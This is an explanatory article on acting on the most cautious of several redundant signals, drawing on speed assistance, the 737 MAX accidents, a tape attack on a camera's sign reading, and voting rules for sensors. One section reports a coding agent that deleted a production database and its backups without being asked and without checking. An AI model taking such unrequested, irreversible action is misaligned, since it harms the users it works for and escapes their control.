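# Acting on the most cautious of several redundant signals: a safeguard against single perception failures in AI agents

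## Redundant signals and the case for trusting the most cautious one

Redundant signals are two or more readings of the same fact, each enough to guide an action on its own. A car can get the speed limit from a stored map or from a camera that watches the roadside. A program that manages databases can check in several ways whether a given database serves real customers. Engineers add extra readings because any single one may be wrong. The extra readings help only if the system uses them, and they will eventually disagree, so someone must decide beforehand which reading the system acts on.

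The problem arises for any agent, which here means a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person approving each step, such as a self-driving car or a program built on a language model that runs commands on a company's servers. When its readings disagree, the agent could average them, go with the majority, follow the source with the best record, or act on the reading that calls for the most caution. The last option is the extreme case of conservative aggregation, which means combining redundant signals so that the more cautious readings decide. When the readings are numbers and lower means more cautious, this becomes the minimum rule, which is to act on the lowest value.

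An agent can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to react to a real hazard, like a smoke detector staying silent during a fire. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reaction to a hazard that isn't there, like the detector going off over burnt toast. With the same sensors, a designer can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and conservative aggregation is a deliberate choice to do so.

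Acting on the most cautious signal is meant to prevent single-perception failures, in which one wrong reading that nothing else checked causes a harmful action. Sensors often err without hurting anyone because another part of the system catches the error. If every sensor errs at once, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, which is a different and harder problem.

### One speed limit, three readings

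Suppose a self-driving car is on a road where the limit is 80 km/h. Its map gives the limit as 80, its camera misreads a sign as 110, and the traffic around it is moving at 78. Under the minimum rule, the car drives at 78, so the camera's mistake has no effect.

On a motorway with a limit of 110 km/h, the same car might get 110 from the map and detect traffic moving at 108, while its camera picks up a 30 sign that applies to an exit lane. Under the minimum rule, the car slows to 30. Drivers behind it then close in at almost 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second, so someone who notices the car from 100 metres away has about four and a half seconds to avoid it.

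| | Map | Camera | Traffic | Average | Lowest reading | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road, misread sign | 80 | 110 | 78 | 89 | 78 | 80 |
| Motorway, exit-lane sign | 110 | 30 | 108 | 83 | 30 | 110 |

Averaging works badly in both cases because it passes part of the camera's error on to the car. The minimum rule works very well on the ordinary road but terribly on the motorway. It protects against readings that are too high, but it makes the car follow the lowest reading whether or not that reading is right.

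The middle reading is also about right in both rows of the table, so these two cases alone don't show that the minimum rule is better than something like a vote. Showing that requires situations where two of the three readings are too high together (an old map and a misread sign, for instance), or where the agent has only two readings and there is no middle.

The three signals measure different things. The map gives the speed limit that someone entered in a database at some point in the past. The camera gives a best guess at the number on a posted sign. Traffic speed reflects how fast other drivers choose to go, which follows the limit only loosely. The signals still count as redundant because, on an ordinary day, each is a usable estimate of the current legal limit where the car is.

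European law similarly distinguishes a fact from a system's reading of it. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and then warns the driver or holds the speed back. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, defines the "applicable" speed limit as the legal maximum for the road and the "perceived" speed limit as whatever the system has obtained, so a single perception failure can make the two differ.

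The same regulation gives priority to the most trusted source. Under its preamble, cameras, map data and machine learning are all allowed as inputs, but a numerical sign at the roadside should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. That principle is hard to fault as law, but a car has only a reading of the sign, which may be wrong. If a designer implemented the principle as "follow the camera", the car would drive at 110 on the ordinary road.

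On the motorway, the camera may have read the number correctly and the system attached it to the wrong lane. Under the European Commission's definitions, a road sign is "applicable" if it applies to at least one lane of the vehicle's carriageway. A sign for an exit lane that still runs alongside the others could well meet that definition, although its limit does not bind a car that is driving straight on. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists a sign between the main road and the exit road among the conditions under which the system may behave abnormally.

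### Is this database live?

The same structure appears when nothing physically moves, as when a software agent is about to delete a database. Companies usually keep a live database, which their customers depend on, and a staging copy for testing changes. Deleting the staging copy is routine, but deleting the live database may be irreversible.

The agent has three signals about whether the database is live. The host name contains the word "staging", which is only what someone chose to call the machine. A configuration file lists the address among the production systems that the company's software connects to. The user has asked the agent to clear out "the old test data", which is evidence of what the user believes. A conservative agent stops if any one of the three suggests that the database is live. If it stops unnecessarily, it has asked the user a question and lost a few minutes. An unnecessary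 stop is much less of a problem here than for the car on the motorway, because a program can usually wait, unlike a car in fast traffic.

In April 2026 an agent made roughly this mistake at PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the production database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent said it had deleted a storage volume to fix a credential mismatch, according to passages quoted by Information Age. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. heise's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent "guessed"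 the deletion would affect only staging and did not verify this. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had not read the documentation of Railway, the cloud provider, on how volumes work across environments.

The agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. A language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation, which need not match the process that led to it, and this explanation reached the public through a founder who also blamed the provider. The deletion itself and its aftermath are better supported. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and widened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

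If the explanation is even approximately right, the agent had one belief about the volume and did not look for other evidence. No rule for combining signals would have helped until something made it collect a second one. Railway's remedy does not depend on what the agent believes. Deletions take effect after two days, which leaves time for a person to notice a mistake.

### Two angle-of-attack sensors and a function that used one

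The best-documented single-perception failure, on the Boeing 737 MAX, killed 346 people. The aircraft had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's and sat higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down whenever the measured angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up.

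According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation board, each of the two flight control computers took its angle measurement from the sensor on its own side, and only one computer was in charge per flight. The left computer was in charge on the first flight after power-up, and the two alternated after that. MCAS therefore always acted on one sensor, and which one depended on how many flights the aircraft had made since it was last switched on.

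On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it the year before. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what to do, then cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The next day a different crew took the aircraft out as Lion Air flight 610, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. It was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so the left computer was in control. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. They trimmed it back up, which reset the function, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Near the end the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75.

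On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. Investigators still disagree about why one of its sensors failed. Ethiopia's report blames electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, tore off the sensor's vane. The disagreement hardly matters here, because in both accounts MCAS acted on wrong data from a single sensor. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors.

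KNKT attributes Boeing's omission of a second sensor mainly to how the company classified the hazard. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. For a hazard in that class, the rules required neither a detailed analysis of single failures nor redundant inputs. If Boeing had classed it one level higher, as "hazardous", the function would have had to rely on sensors with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, which in practice means using two. KNKT estimated the actual failure rate in the MAX fleet at about one in a million flight hours, which would have missed the stricter target by a factor of ten, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single failure in a young fleet.

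In the redesign, the software compares the two sensors' readings and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose the threshold to allow for mechanical tolerances and for the different airflow on the two sides of the fuselage. When a faulty sensor triggers the block, the pilots see an alert that requires no action, and the flight continues without MCAS.

Boeing's redesigned software follows conservative aggregation in spirit, but it ranks actions rather than sensor readings. When the two sensors disagree, it treats leaving the stabiliser alone as safer than moving it. It isn't clear which of the two readings would be the more cautious one. A high angle of attack warns of a stall, so someone thinking mainly about stalls would choose the higher reading, but a rule that always acted on that reading would have pushed the nose down on both accident flights.

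### A strip of tape on a 35 mph sign

The second case was a test, and nobody was hurt. In February 2020 the security firm McAfee published the results of an 18-month project on fooling the image classifiers in cars. In the laboratory, its researchers used a webcam and specially computed stickers to make a classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45. They then tested two 2016 Teslas on signs with stickers. The cars' Mobileye cameras read speed signs and displayed the limit to the driver. The camera misread the 35 as 85. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the misreading would stop, and ended up with a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The display still showed 85. Many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered.

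These cars could also use the reading to set their speed. If the driver double-tapped a lever, cruise control engaged at the limit the camera had read, and in the test the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The tester braked long before it reached that speed. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, presented the result as an example of the vulnerabilities of automated driving, but McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

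McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not make it misread the sign, though the researchers described their testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The European Commission has since addressed the general problem. Its rules, in force for new vehicle types since July 2022, list vandalised and manipulated signs among the things a speed-assistance system may encounter, and describe the combination of a camera, satellite positioning and an up-to-date digital map as the state of the art.

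In its account, McAfee does not mention the 2016 cars comparing signs with a map. With a map that held the correct limit, the minimum rule would have kept the car at 35. This is the same as the ordinary-road example, except that someone caused the misreading on purpose. To make the car speed, an attacker would then have had to corrupt the map as well as the sign, but altering the sign with tape or a marker pen would still have been enough to make it crawl.

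### The argument in four premises

The case for acting on the most cautious signal can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Single readings fail unnoticed: some wrong readings reach the agent looking exactly like right ones.
2. Readings can be ordered by caution: given two of them, the designer can tell which one calls for the safer action.
3. They do not all fail together: when one reading errs towards danger, at least one of the others usually does not.
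4. Needless caution is cheap beside a miss.

If all four premises hold, the agent should act on the most cautious reading it has. Without the first, the agent could throw out the bad reading and use the rest. Without the second, "most cautious" has no definite meaning, and two sensible people might easily define it in opposite ways, as the MCAS case showed. If the third fails, the lowest of three readings may be as wrong as the other two. The exit-lane sign challenges the fourth, since a car doing 30 on a motorway can also kill people. Nothing in the cases so far settles these last three premises. The cases involve one aircraft type, two old cars and a deleted database, and none of them measures how often sensors share an error or how much harm a false alarm does on average.

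The first premise is better supported. The FAA calls the failure it describes "valid erroneous" data. On the 737 MAX, a unit between the sensor and the flight control computer checks the sensor's electrical circuit and stops labelling the data as valid if it finds a broken or shorted wire. It doesn't check whether the angle is correct. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor leaves the circuit intact, so the unit passes on a wrong angle labelled "valid".

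Speed-assistance systems can also misread a sign without warning the driver. The European Commission requires a warning light when the system detects an electrical fault or an obscured sensor, and a question mark beside the number when the system has no limit to offer and displays an assumed one. These requirements are sensible for cases where the camera sees nothing, but neither applies when it confidently reads a 35 sign as 85.

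The history of the Lion Air sensor shows how many checks a wrong reading can get past. The repair shop did not detect the sensor's error. The engineer in Denpasar reported a satisfactory installation test but did not record the values, and when Boeing and the NTSB later repeated the test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, the aircraft's own equipment flagged it. The stall warning went off on the next flight, but the crew left it out of the maintenance log. During the last take-off, the flight recorder stored two angles some 21 degrees apart. The right-hand sensor had been working all along, but the cockpit displayed no alert because the one for such a disagreement worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional gauge.

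All of these cases are on record because something went wrong, so they show that unnoticed failures happen but give little indication of how often. For the 737, KNKT cites 25 activations of the stall warning in 17 years, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, over more than 240 million flight hours, which gives a rough rate of one per ten million hours. Cameras that read road signs almost certainly fail far more often, given the dirt, glare, damage and misplaced signs that regulators and manufacturers warn about.

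The premise is also easy to overstate, because the system does detect many failed readings, as with the broken wire. In those cases the agent can drop the faulty signal and use the others, without needing to default to the most cautious one.

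## Any, most or all: rules for combining signals

Engineers mostly choose among three rules for combining yes-or-no signals that disagree. Under the one-out-of-n rule, the agent takes the cautious action if any of its n signals calls for it. The majority rule requires more than half of the signals to call for it, such as two out of three, and the unanimity rule requires all of them to.

Only one of the database agent's three signals, the configuration file, indicated a need for caution. The agent therefore stops and asks the user under the one-out-of-three rule, but deletes the database under the majority or unanimity rule.

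The names "any" and "all" can mislead because they depend on whether one counts votes for stopping or for going ahead. Stopping when any signal indicates danger is the same as going ahead only when all signals indicate safety. Boeing's redesigned MCAS acts only while its two sensors roughly agree, which sounds like an "all" rule, but one deviating sensor is enough to keep it from moving the stabiliser. Safety engineers usually count votes for the cautious action, and by that count Boeing's rule is close to one-out-of-two.

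### Error rates when errors are independent

Suppose a car has three channels, each consisting of a sensor and software that uses the sensor's data to decide whether there is a hazard. Each channel misses 1% of real hazards (the miss rate, m) and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of situations without a hazard (the false-alarm rate, f). Suppose also that the channels' errors are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real channels often violate this assumption, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

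Under the one-out-of-three rule, the car misses a hazard only if all three channels miss it, which happens with probability m³, or one in a million. Any one channel can cause a false alarm, so the car's false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)³, or 0.3%, just under three times the rate of a single channel.

By contrast, requiring all three channels to agree before braking makes misses more common and false alarms rarer. If one channel fails to detect a hazard, the car doesn't brake, so it misses 1 − (1 − m)³ of hazards, or about 3%. A false alarm requires all three channels to err at once, which happens with probability f³, or one in a billion.

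The majority rule fails when at least two of the three channels err. Each of the three pairs of channels misses the same hazard with probability m². Adding these probabilities triple-counts the case where all three channels miss, so subtracting the two extra counts gives a miss rate of 3m² − 2m³, or about 0.03%. Replacing m with f gives a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a million.

The two rates apply to different situations, and hazards are usually rare. If 100 of every million decisions involve a real hazard, the rules give the following average totals.

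| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per million decisions | False alarms per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| One-out-of-three | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 0.0001 | 2,997 |
| Majority | 0.03% | 3 in a million | 0.03 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 3% | 1 in a billion | 3 | 0.001 |

Of the three rules, only majority voting produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single channel. One-out-of-three has by far the fewest misses, but compared with majority voting it adds about 100,000 false alarms for every miss it prevents. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. It might be for an agent that only has to ask a user a question when an alarm is raised, but it almost certainly isn't for a car on a motorway.

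The same reasoning extends to any number of channels. If the cautious action needs votes from at least k of n channels, the system misses when at least n − k + 1 channels miss, and it raises a false alarm when at least k channels raise one. For small error rates, the system's miss rate is roughly proportional to m raised to the power n − k + 1, and its false-alarm rate to f raised to the power k. The two exponents add up to n + 1, so for a given number of channels, increasing one exponent reduces the other.

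With two independent channels, acting when either one signals danger squares the rate of missed dangers but roughly doubles the rate of false alarms. Acting only when both signal danger has the opposite effect. No rule that counts the votes of two channels can reduce both errors, which is why majority voting starts at three.

If any two of five channels can trigger braking, the car misses about 5 hazards in 100 million and raises a false alarm in about 1 situation in 100,000. Both rates are lower than under one-out-of-three, and the rule is still cautious because the car brakes even when three of the five channels detect no hazard. An agent with many signals can therefore lean towards caution without acting on a single signal alone, though each added channel makes it harder to believe that the channels are all independent.

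Majority voting reduces an error only if each channel makes that error less than half the time. Suppose that on a dark road each channel misses 60% of pedestrians in dark clothing. A majority of three would then miss 65% of them, more than a single channel would, while one-out-of-three would miss only 22%. The case for acting on a single detection is therefore stronger when a hazard is harder to detect.

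Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) found a similar limit in hardware in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*. They modelled sensors and microcontrollers that fail at constant rates and never recover, and calculated how likely different designs were to keep working over time. The designs that lasted longest needed only one working component out of several. A design that needed two of three sensors and two of three controllers was less reliable than one sensor with one controller for much of its service life.

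Julitz and colleagues nevertheless recommend majority designs, because a one-out-of-n system cannot check its own inputs without extra hardware. When one component of three disagrees with the others, a majority system can treat it as suspect and switch it off. This is an advantage, but their model covers parts that stop working, not sensors that still work but misread a sign. A car that brakes on any channel's request could also record which channel keeps disagreeing and send it for repair, though it would still brake on that channel's requests until then.

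### Why BMW requires a second sensor

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car requests it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind it and work through one hazard in detail, in which the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane and that vehicle is suddenly in front of the BMW.

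In their example, this happens once every 50 hours of driving. A car that fails to react always hits the obstacle, and one such crash in ten is fatal. If the designers allow at most one fatal crash from this hazard per billion hours of driving, the system can fail to react in at most one case in two million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about two million runs without a failure.

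The proposed design therefore uses three channels, one each for a radar, a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each channel tracks objects on its own and checks whether the car is still at a safe distance from them. If not, the channel requests emergency braking. The car brakes when at least two channels request it.

A one-out-of-three rule would miss fewer obstacles, but a phantom obstacle in any one channel could trigger unnecessary hard braking, which Werling and colleagues treat as a hazard with its own safety requirements. When two votes are needed, no single channel can cause a false stop or prevent a necessary one. The production car has a more complicated design but follows the same principle, switching to a safe fallback path when the checks of at least two channels fail.

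They illustrate the benefit with 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors fail to detect the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials may still have a miss rate above zero. They therefore estimate each rate as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. In Bayesian statistics, this is the average miss rate expected after the test if every possible rate was equally likely before it.

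With unequal rates, the miss rate of the majority rule is p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃. The three products are 2/1002², 3/1002² and 6/1002², and the correction for triple misses is tiny, so the rule misses about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times the 1,000 in the example, to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car.

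On the same figures, a one-out-of-three rule would miss 6/1002³ of pedestrians, or about 6 in a billion. That is about 1,800 times fewer than with majority voting, but it holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause blinded all three sensors once in a million encounters, the miss rate would be more than a hundred times higher.

Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism for clarity, particularly in the numbers. The figures don't describe BMW's sensors, but they give a sense of what the designers gave up. The example of the partly blocked lane uses the same miss counts and allows the system only one failure in two million cases. Majority voting, which misses 1.1 in 100,000, would exceed that limit about twentyfold, while one-out-of-three would meet it easily.

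More testing could close the gap without changing the rule. By the same formula, if each sensor completed about 2,450 test-track runs without a miss, the estimate for the majority rule would fall to one in two million. That is a lot of runs, though far fewer than two million.

Mobileye, whose older cameras McAfee fooled with tape, made a more direct case against one-out-of-three in slides for a press conference in January 2025. According to the slides, if a car with three sensors brakes whenever any of them indicates the need, unnecessary braking becomes more likely "by a factor of 3". Mobileye also prefers two out of three. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, had explained why at an event the year before. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they state that if each sensor errs with probability at most ε and the errors are independent,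 the probability that a majority vote errs is of the order of ε². This agrees with the formula above, in which 3ε² is the largest term when ε is small.

The tripling argument is correct, and three is the upper limit because simultaneous false alarms cause only one unnecessary stop. But how much tripling matters depends on the original rate. Nobody would notice an increase from one phantom stop to three in ten million kilometres, but an increase from one a day to three would make a car unsellable. The argument also leaves out missed hazards. With the error rates used earlier, majority voting misses about 300 times as many hazards as one-out-of-three.

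The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence for majority voting in general than it may seem, because both build cars or systems for dense traffic, where braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. A delivery robot on an empty pavement could stop three times as often without much harm.

### Votes among imperfect detectors

The sensors in BMW's example miss at most a few pedestrians in a thousand. Software that has to find every car and person in an image makes errors much more often, and the results of voting are then less clear-cut. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. An N-version system combines the outputs of several separately built programs or models that do the same task. Nagao and Machida also included systems in which a single model processes images from several cameras.

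They compared three voting methods. The affirmative method keeps an object if any version detects it, which is the one-out-of-n rule applied to detections. The consensus method keeps an object if at least half of the versions detect it. This differs from the majority rule only when the number of versions is even, because exactly half is then enough. With two versions, it is the same as the affirmative method. The unanimous method keeps only objects that every version detects. Two detections count as the same object if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough.

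Nagao and Machida also propose two measures that don't depend on the voting method. Both include the real objects in an image and the phantoms that any version reports. Coverage is the average share of these items that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the average share that all versions get right. The reliability of any voting method must lie between the two, because a vote can't recover an object that every version missed and never discards what all of them got right.

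The upper bound is optimistic because, to reach it, a system would have to keep every correct detection made by only one version and drop every phantom reported by only one version. A rule that only counts votes can't distinguish the two, since each has one vote. The system would need other information, such as how confident the version was or how far away the object appeared.

In the first experiment, five cameras were mounted side by side on the front of a simulated car, at most 60 centimetres from the centre, and the same model processed all their images. In the second, five different models processed the images from the centre camera. The table gives mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1 that rises when a system finds more of the objects or makes fewer false detections.

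| Versions | Cameras: any | Cameras: half or more | Cameras: all | Models: any | Models: half or more | Models: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.394 | 0.308 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

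Extra cameras lowered the score under every method, although coverage rose from 0.81 with one camera to 0.90 with five. This was probably because the added cameras were less accurate by the measure used. Nagao and Machida scored each camera against the objects visible from the centre. The centre camera alone achieved 0.522, its two nearest neighbours about 0.39, and the outer two between 0.21 and 0.24. From a different position, an object can be partly hidden or appear in another part of the image, so a sensible detection may not match the expected box. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cars that first convert all their camera images into one common map of the surroundings.

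Extra models raised the score at first under the affirmative and consensus methods. Here, too, much of the apparent gain from redundancy came from adding better models. The second, third and fourth models scored 0.530, 0.588 and 0.570 on their own, all better than the first. The fifth scored only 0.427, and adding it lowered the result under all three methods. The third model alone did as well as four models under the affirmative method, and only the consensus of four models, at 0.609, beat it.

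As the number of models grew from one to five, certainty fell from 0.81 to 0.63 and coverage rose to 0.96. All five models were therefore wrong together on about 4% of items, compared with the 0.03% expected if each erred independently at the first model's rate.

Nagao and Machida then tested every pair and trio from a pool of seven models. The affirmative method scored higher than the consensus method in 31 of the 35 trios. When detectors miss many objects, as with the pedestrians on the dark road, accepting a find by any one of them helps a lot. The scoring probably also favours the affirmative method, because mean average precision penalises a phantom only lightly if the model reported it with low confidence, even though a car that braked for it would suffer the full consequences.

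They advise designers to choose the affirmative or consensus method when coverage is high, and the unanimous method when certainty is high. Their results support only the first half of that advice. Certainty correlated with the score under the unanimous method, but that method scored highest in none of the 56 pairs and trios. Unanimity might still suit a task where phantoms do more harm than misses, which this score doesn't measure. The study also used a single simulated town and treated all objects alike, so a distant parked car counted as much as a child in front of the bumper.

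### The lowest of several numbers

A majority vote needs a question with two possible answers. Mobileye points out that three driving systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight, leaving no majority. Its solution is to have one system check another's plan, with a third in reserve. Numbers are easier to combine because they can be ordered. Instead of following the minimum rule, an agent can act on the median (the middle value) or the mean (the average).

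Taking the minimum or the median of three readings is equivalent to voting. The minimum is below 50 exactly when at least one reading is, and the median is below 50 exactly when at least two are. The same holds for any other threshold, so taking the minimum is the same as applying the one-out-of-three rule at every possible speed, and taking the median is the same as applying the majority rule. The mean doesn't correspond to a voting rule in this way, and a single extreme reading can shift it by any amount.

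The minimum rule gives a result that is too low on average, even when each reading is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This is because the lowest of several readings tends to be one with a negative error.

The minimum of two readings a and b is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, their midpoint less half the gap between them. The midpoint is right on average, so the minimum falls below the truth by half the average gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap averages 2σ/√π, which puts the minimum σ/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations, below the truth on average.

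For three readings, the gaps between the three pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest reading to the highest. That distance therefore averages 3σ/√π, or 1.69σ. Because the errors are symmetric, the lowest reading is on average half that distance, or 0.85 standard deviations, below the truth. The shortfall grows to 1.16 standard deviations with five readings and 1.54 with ten.

Suppose a car is on a road with a limit of 80 km/h, and its readings have a standard deviation of 4 km/h. Under the minimum rule, it would drive at an average of about 77.7 km/h with two signals, 76.6 with three and 75.3 with five, even though no signal has failed or is too low on average. Each added signal makes the car more cautious, whether or not road conditions require it.

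| Rule for three readings | Average error | Standard deviation of the result | Chance that the result is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.58σ | 50% |
| Median | 0 | 0.67σ | 50% |
| Minimum | −0.85σ | 0.75σ | 12.5% |

The minimum is too high only if all the readings are too high. With three readings this happens one time in eight, and each further signal halves the chance. But if ordinary noise is the only problem, subtracting 0.66σ from the mean of three readings gives the same protection. The result is also too high one time in eight, and it is closer to the truth on average than the minimum is.

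The minimum rule handles gross errors, such as the misread sign on the ordinary road, better than the median does. It still gives a sensible speed when two of three readings are far too high, while the median does not. However, a single exit-lane sign is enough to make the minimum too low.

A designer who knows the size of the ordinary noise can add the average shortfall back, for example by driving at the minimum plus 0.85σ. When all the sensors are working, the car then no longer drives too slowly on average, and one or two wildly high readings still have little effect. But ordinary noise makes the result too high about half the time, as with the mean and the median. The correction must also change when a sensor drops out, because the minimum of two readings falls short by less than the minimum of three.

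Noisier signals increase the shortfall. If a car has one good sensor with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, adding an equally good one lowers the average speed under the minimum rule by 1.1 km/h. Adding a poor one with a standard deviation of 10 km/h lowers it by 4.1 km/h. A weighted mean can give the poor sensor little weight, but the minimum rule uses its reading whenever it is the lowest.

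## Whether the lower estimate is the safer one

The minimum rule protects an agent only if the lower of two readings is also the safer one to act on. For that, the readings must share one scale, expected harm must fall steadily as the agent moves down it, and the agent must be able to stay safely at the bottom.

Speed limits must be in the same unit before the lower one can be chosen, and the unit on a road sign depends on the country. A sign that shows 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Britain. If a French car's software missed the border crossing, it would read the British sign as 50 km/h, and the minimum rule would keep the car at that speed while the surrounding traffic drove at 80 km/h. Under the European Commission's rules, a speed-assistance system that needs to know the country must either detect it or let the driver select it.

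Whether a lower estimate is safer depends on what the agent uses it for. A lorry driver approaching a low bridge is safer assuming the lowest plausible clearance for the bridge and the greatest plausible height for the lorry. As the 737 MAX showed, a designer has to specify what action a reading will inform before deciding which reading is the most cautious.

The database agent can wait, but a car on a motorway often has no safe place to stay. Its slowest option is to stop, but Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) note in *The Safety Shell*, a study of backup systems for automated driving, that stopping in the fast lane is not a safe state.

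### Cautious beliefs and cautious actions

An agent can assume the worst without reacting drastically. A car that assumes the 30 sign applies could brake hard, ease off the accelerator, warn the driver or hand over control. If the assumption is wrong, some of these responses could do far more harm than others.

Slowing gently gives the agent time to find out which reading was wrong. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes a car from 108 km/h to 30 km/h in about 7 seconds and 140 metres. At 0.5 metres per second squared, the same change takes 43 seconds and 830 metres. After the first ten seconds the car is still travelling at 90 km/h, and by then it has probably passed the exit and its cameras may have picked up another sign.

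Speed assistance in the EU works on this principle. The warning must start after three seconds if the car is at least 30% over the perceived limit, and after six if it is only just over. A warning sound may last no more than five seconds. Manufacturers may have the car limit its speed instead, but it must not decelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. For most drivers, a misread sign therefore results in a few seconds of beeping.

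Responding gently to the most cautious reading works when harm builds up slowly, as it does when a car is driving somewhat too fast, or when the agent can ask someone. It doesn't help when that reading is a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The car then has to brake now or not at all, so accepting the cautious reading is nearly the same as acting on it.

### Driving slower than the traffic

In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon published a study of 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway. Crash rates were lowest for drivers near the average traffic speed and rose on both sides of it, forming a U-shape now known as the Solomon curve. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, Julie Cirillo carried out a similar study of 2,000 vehicles on interstate highways in 1968, looking at crashes that involved two or more vehicles.

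Later work weakened the evidence that a car moving well below the speed of traffic is in as much danger as one moving well above it, as the curve implies. According to a review quoted in *Brush up on the Solomon Curve*, from the Arizona cycling group CAzBike, driving much slower than average carried far less extra risk when investigators left out vehicles that were entering the road or slowing to leave it. Drivers more than two standard deviations above the average speed had the greatest risk. Kitsap Daily News' *Should I keep up with flow of traffic* adds that only one of Solomon's 35 road segments was what people would now call a freeway.

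The correction is fair if the question is whether habitually slow drivers cause crashes. It is less reassuring about a car that slows down for a misread sign, because the vehicles the investigators excluded include those most like it, the ones that lose speed in moving traffic. A driver slowing to turn off also warns others by indicating, which a car that has misread a sign would not do.

Large differences in speed can also be expected to cause trouble because more vehicles catch up with a slower car. If a lane has 20 vehicles per kilometre, all doing 108 km/h, then 160 vehicles an hour catch up with a car doing 100 km/h, or 1.6 for each kilometre it drives. For a car doing 30 km/h, the figure is 1,560 an hour, or 52 per kilometre. Each of those drivers has to notice the slower car and then brake or change lanes.

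A rough model shows where slower stops being safer. Suppose the harm from hazards ahead is av², where v is the car's speed, and the harm from traffic behind is b(u − v)², where u is the traffic's speed. The total is lowest at v = ub/(a + b). On an empty road b is zero, so slower is always safer, down to a standstill. On a busy motorway where b is nine times a, the best speed is 90% of the traffic's, and slowing below that adds harm. The real curves surely have other shapes, but any model with both kinds of hazard will have such a turning point.

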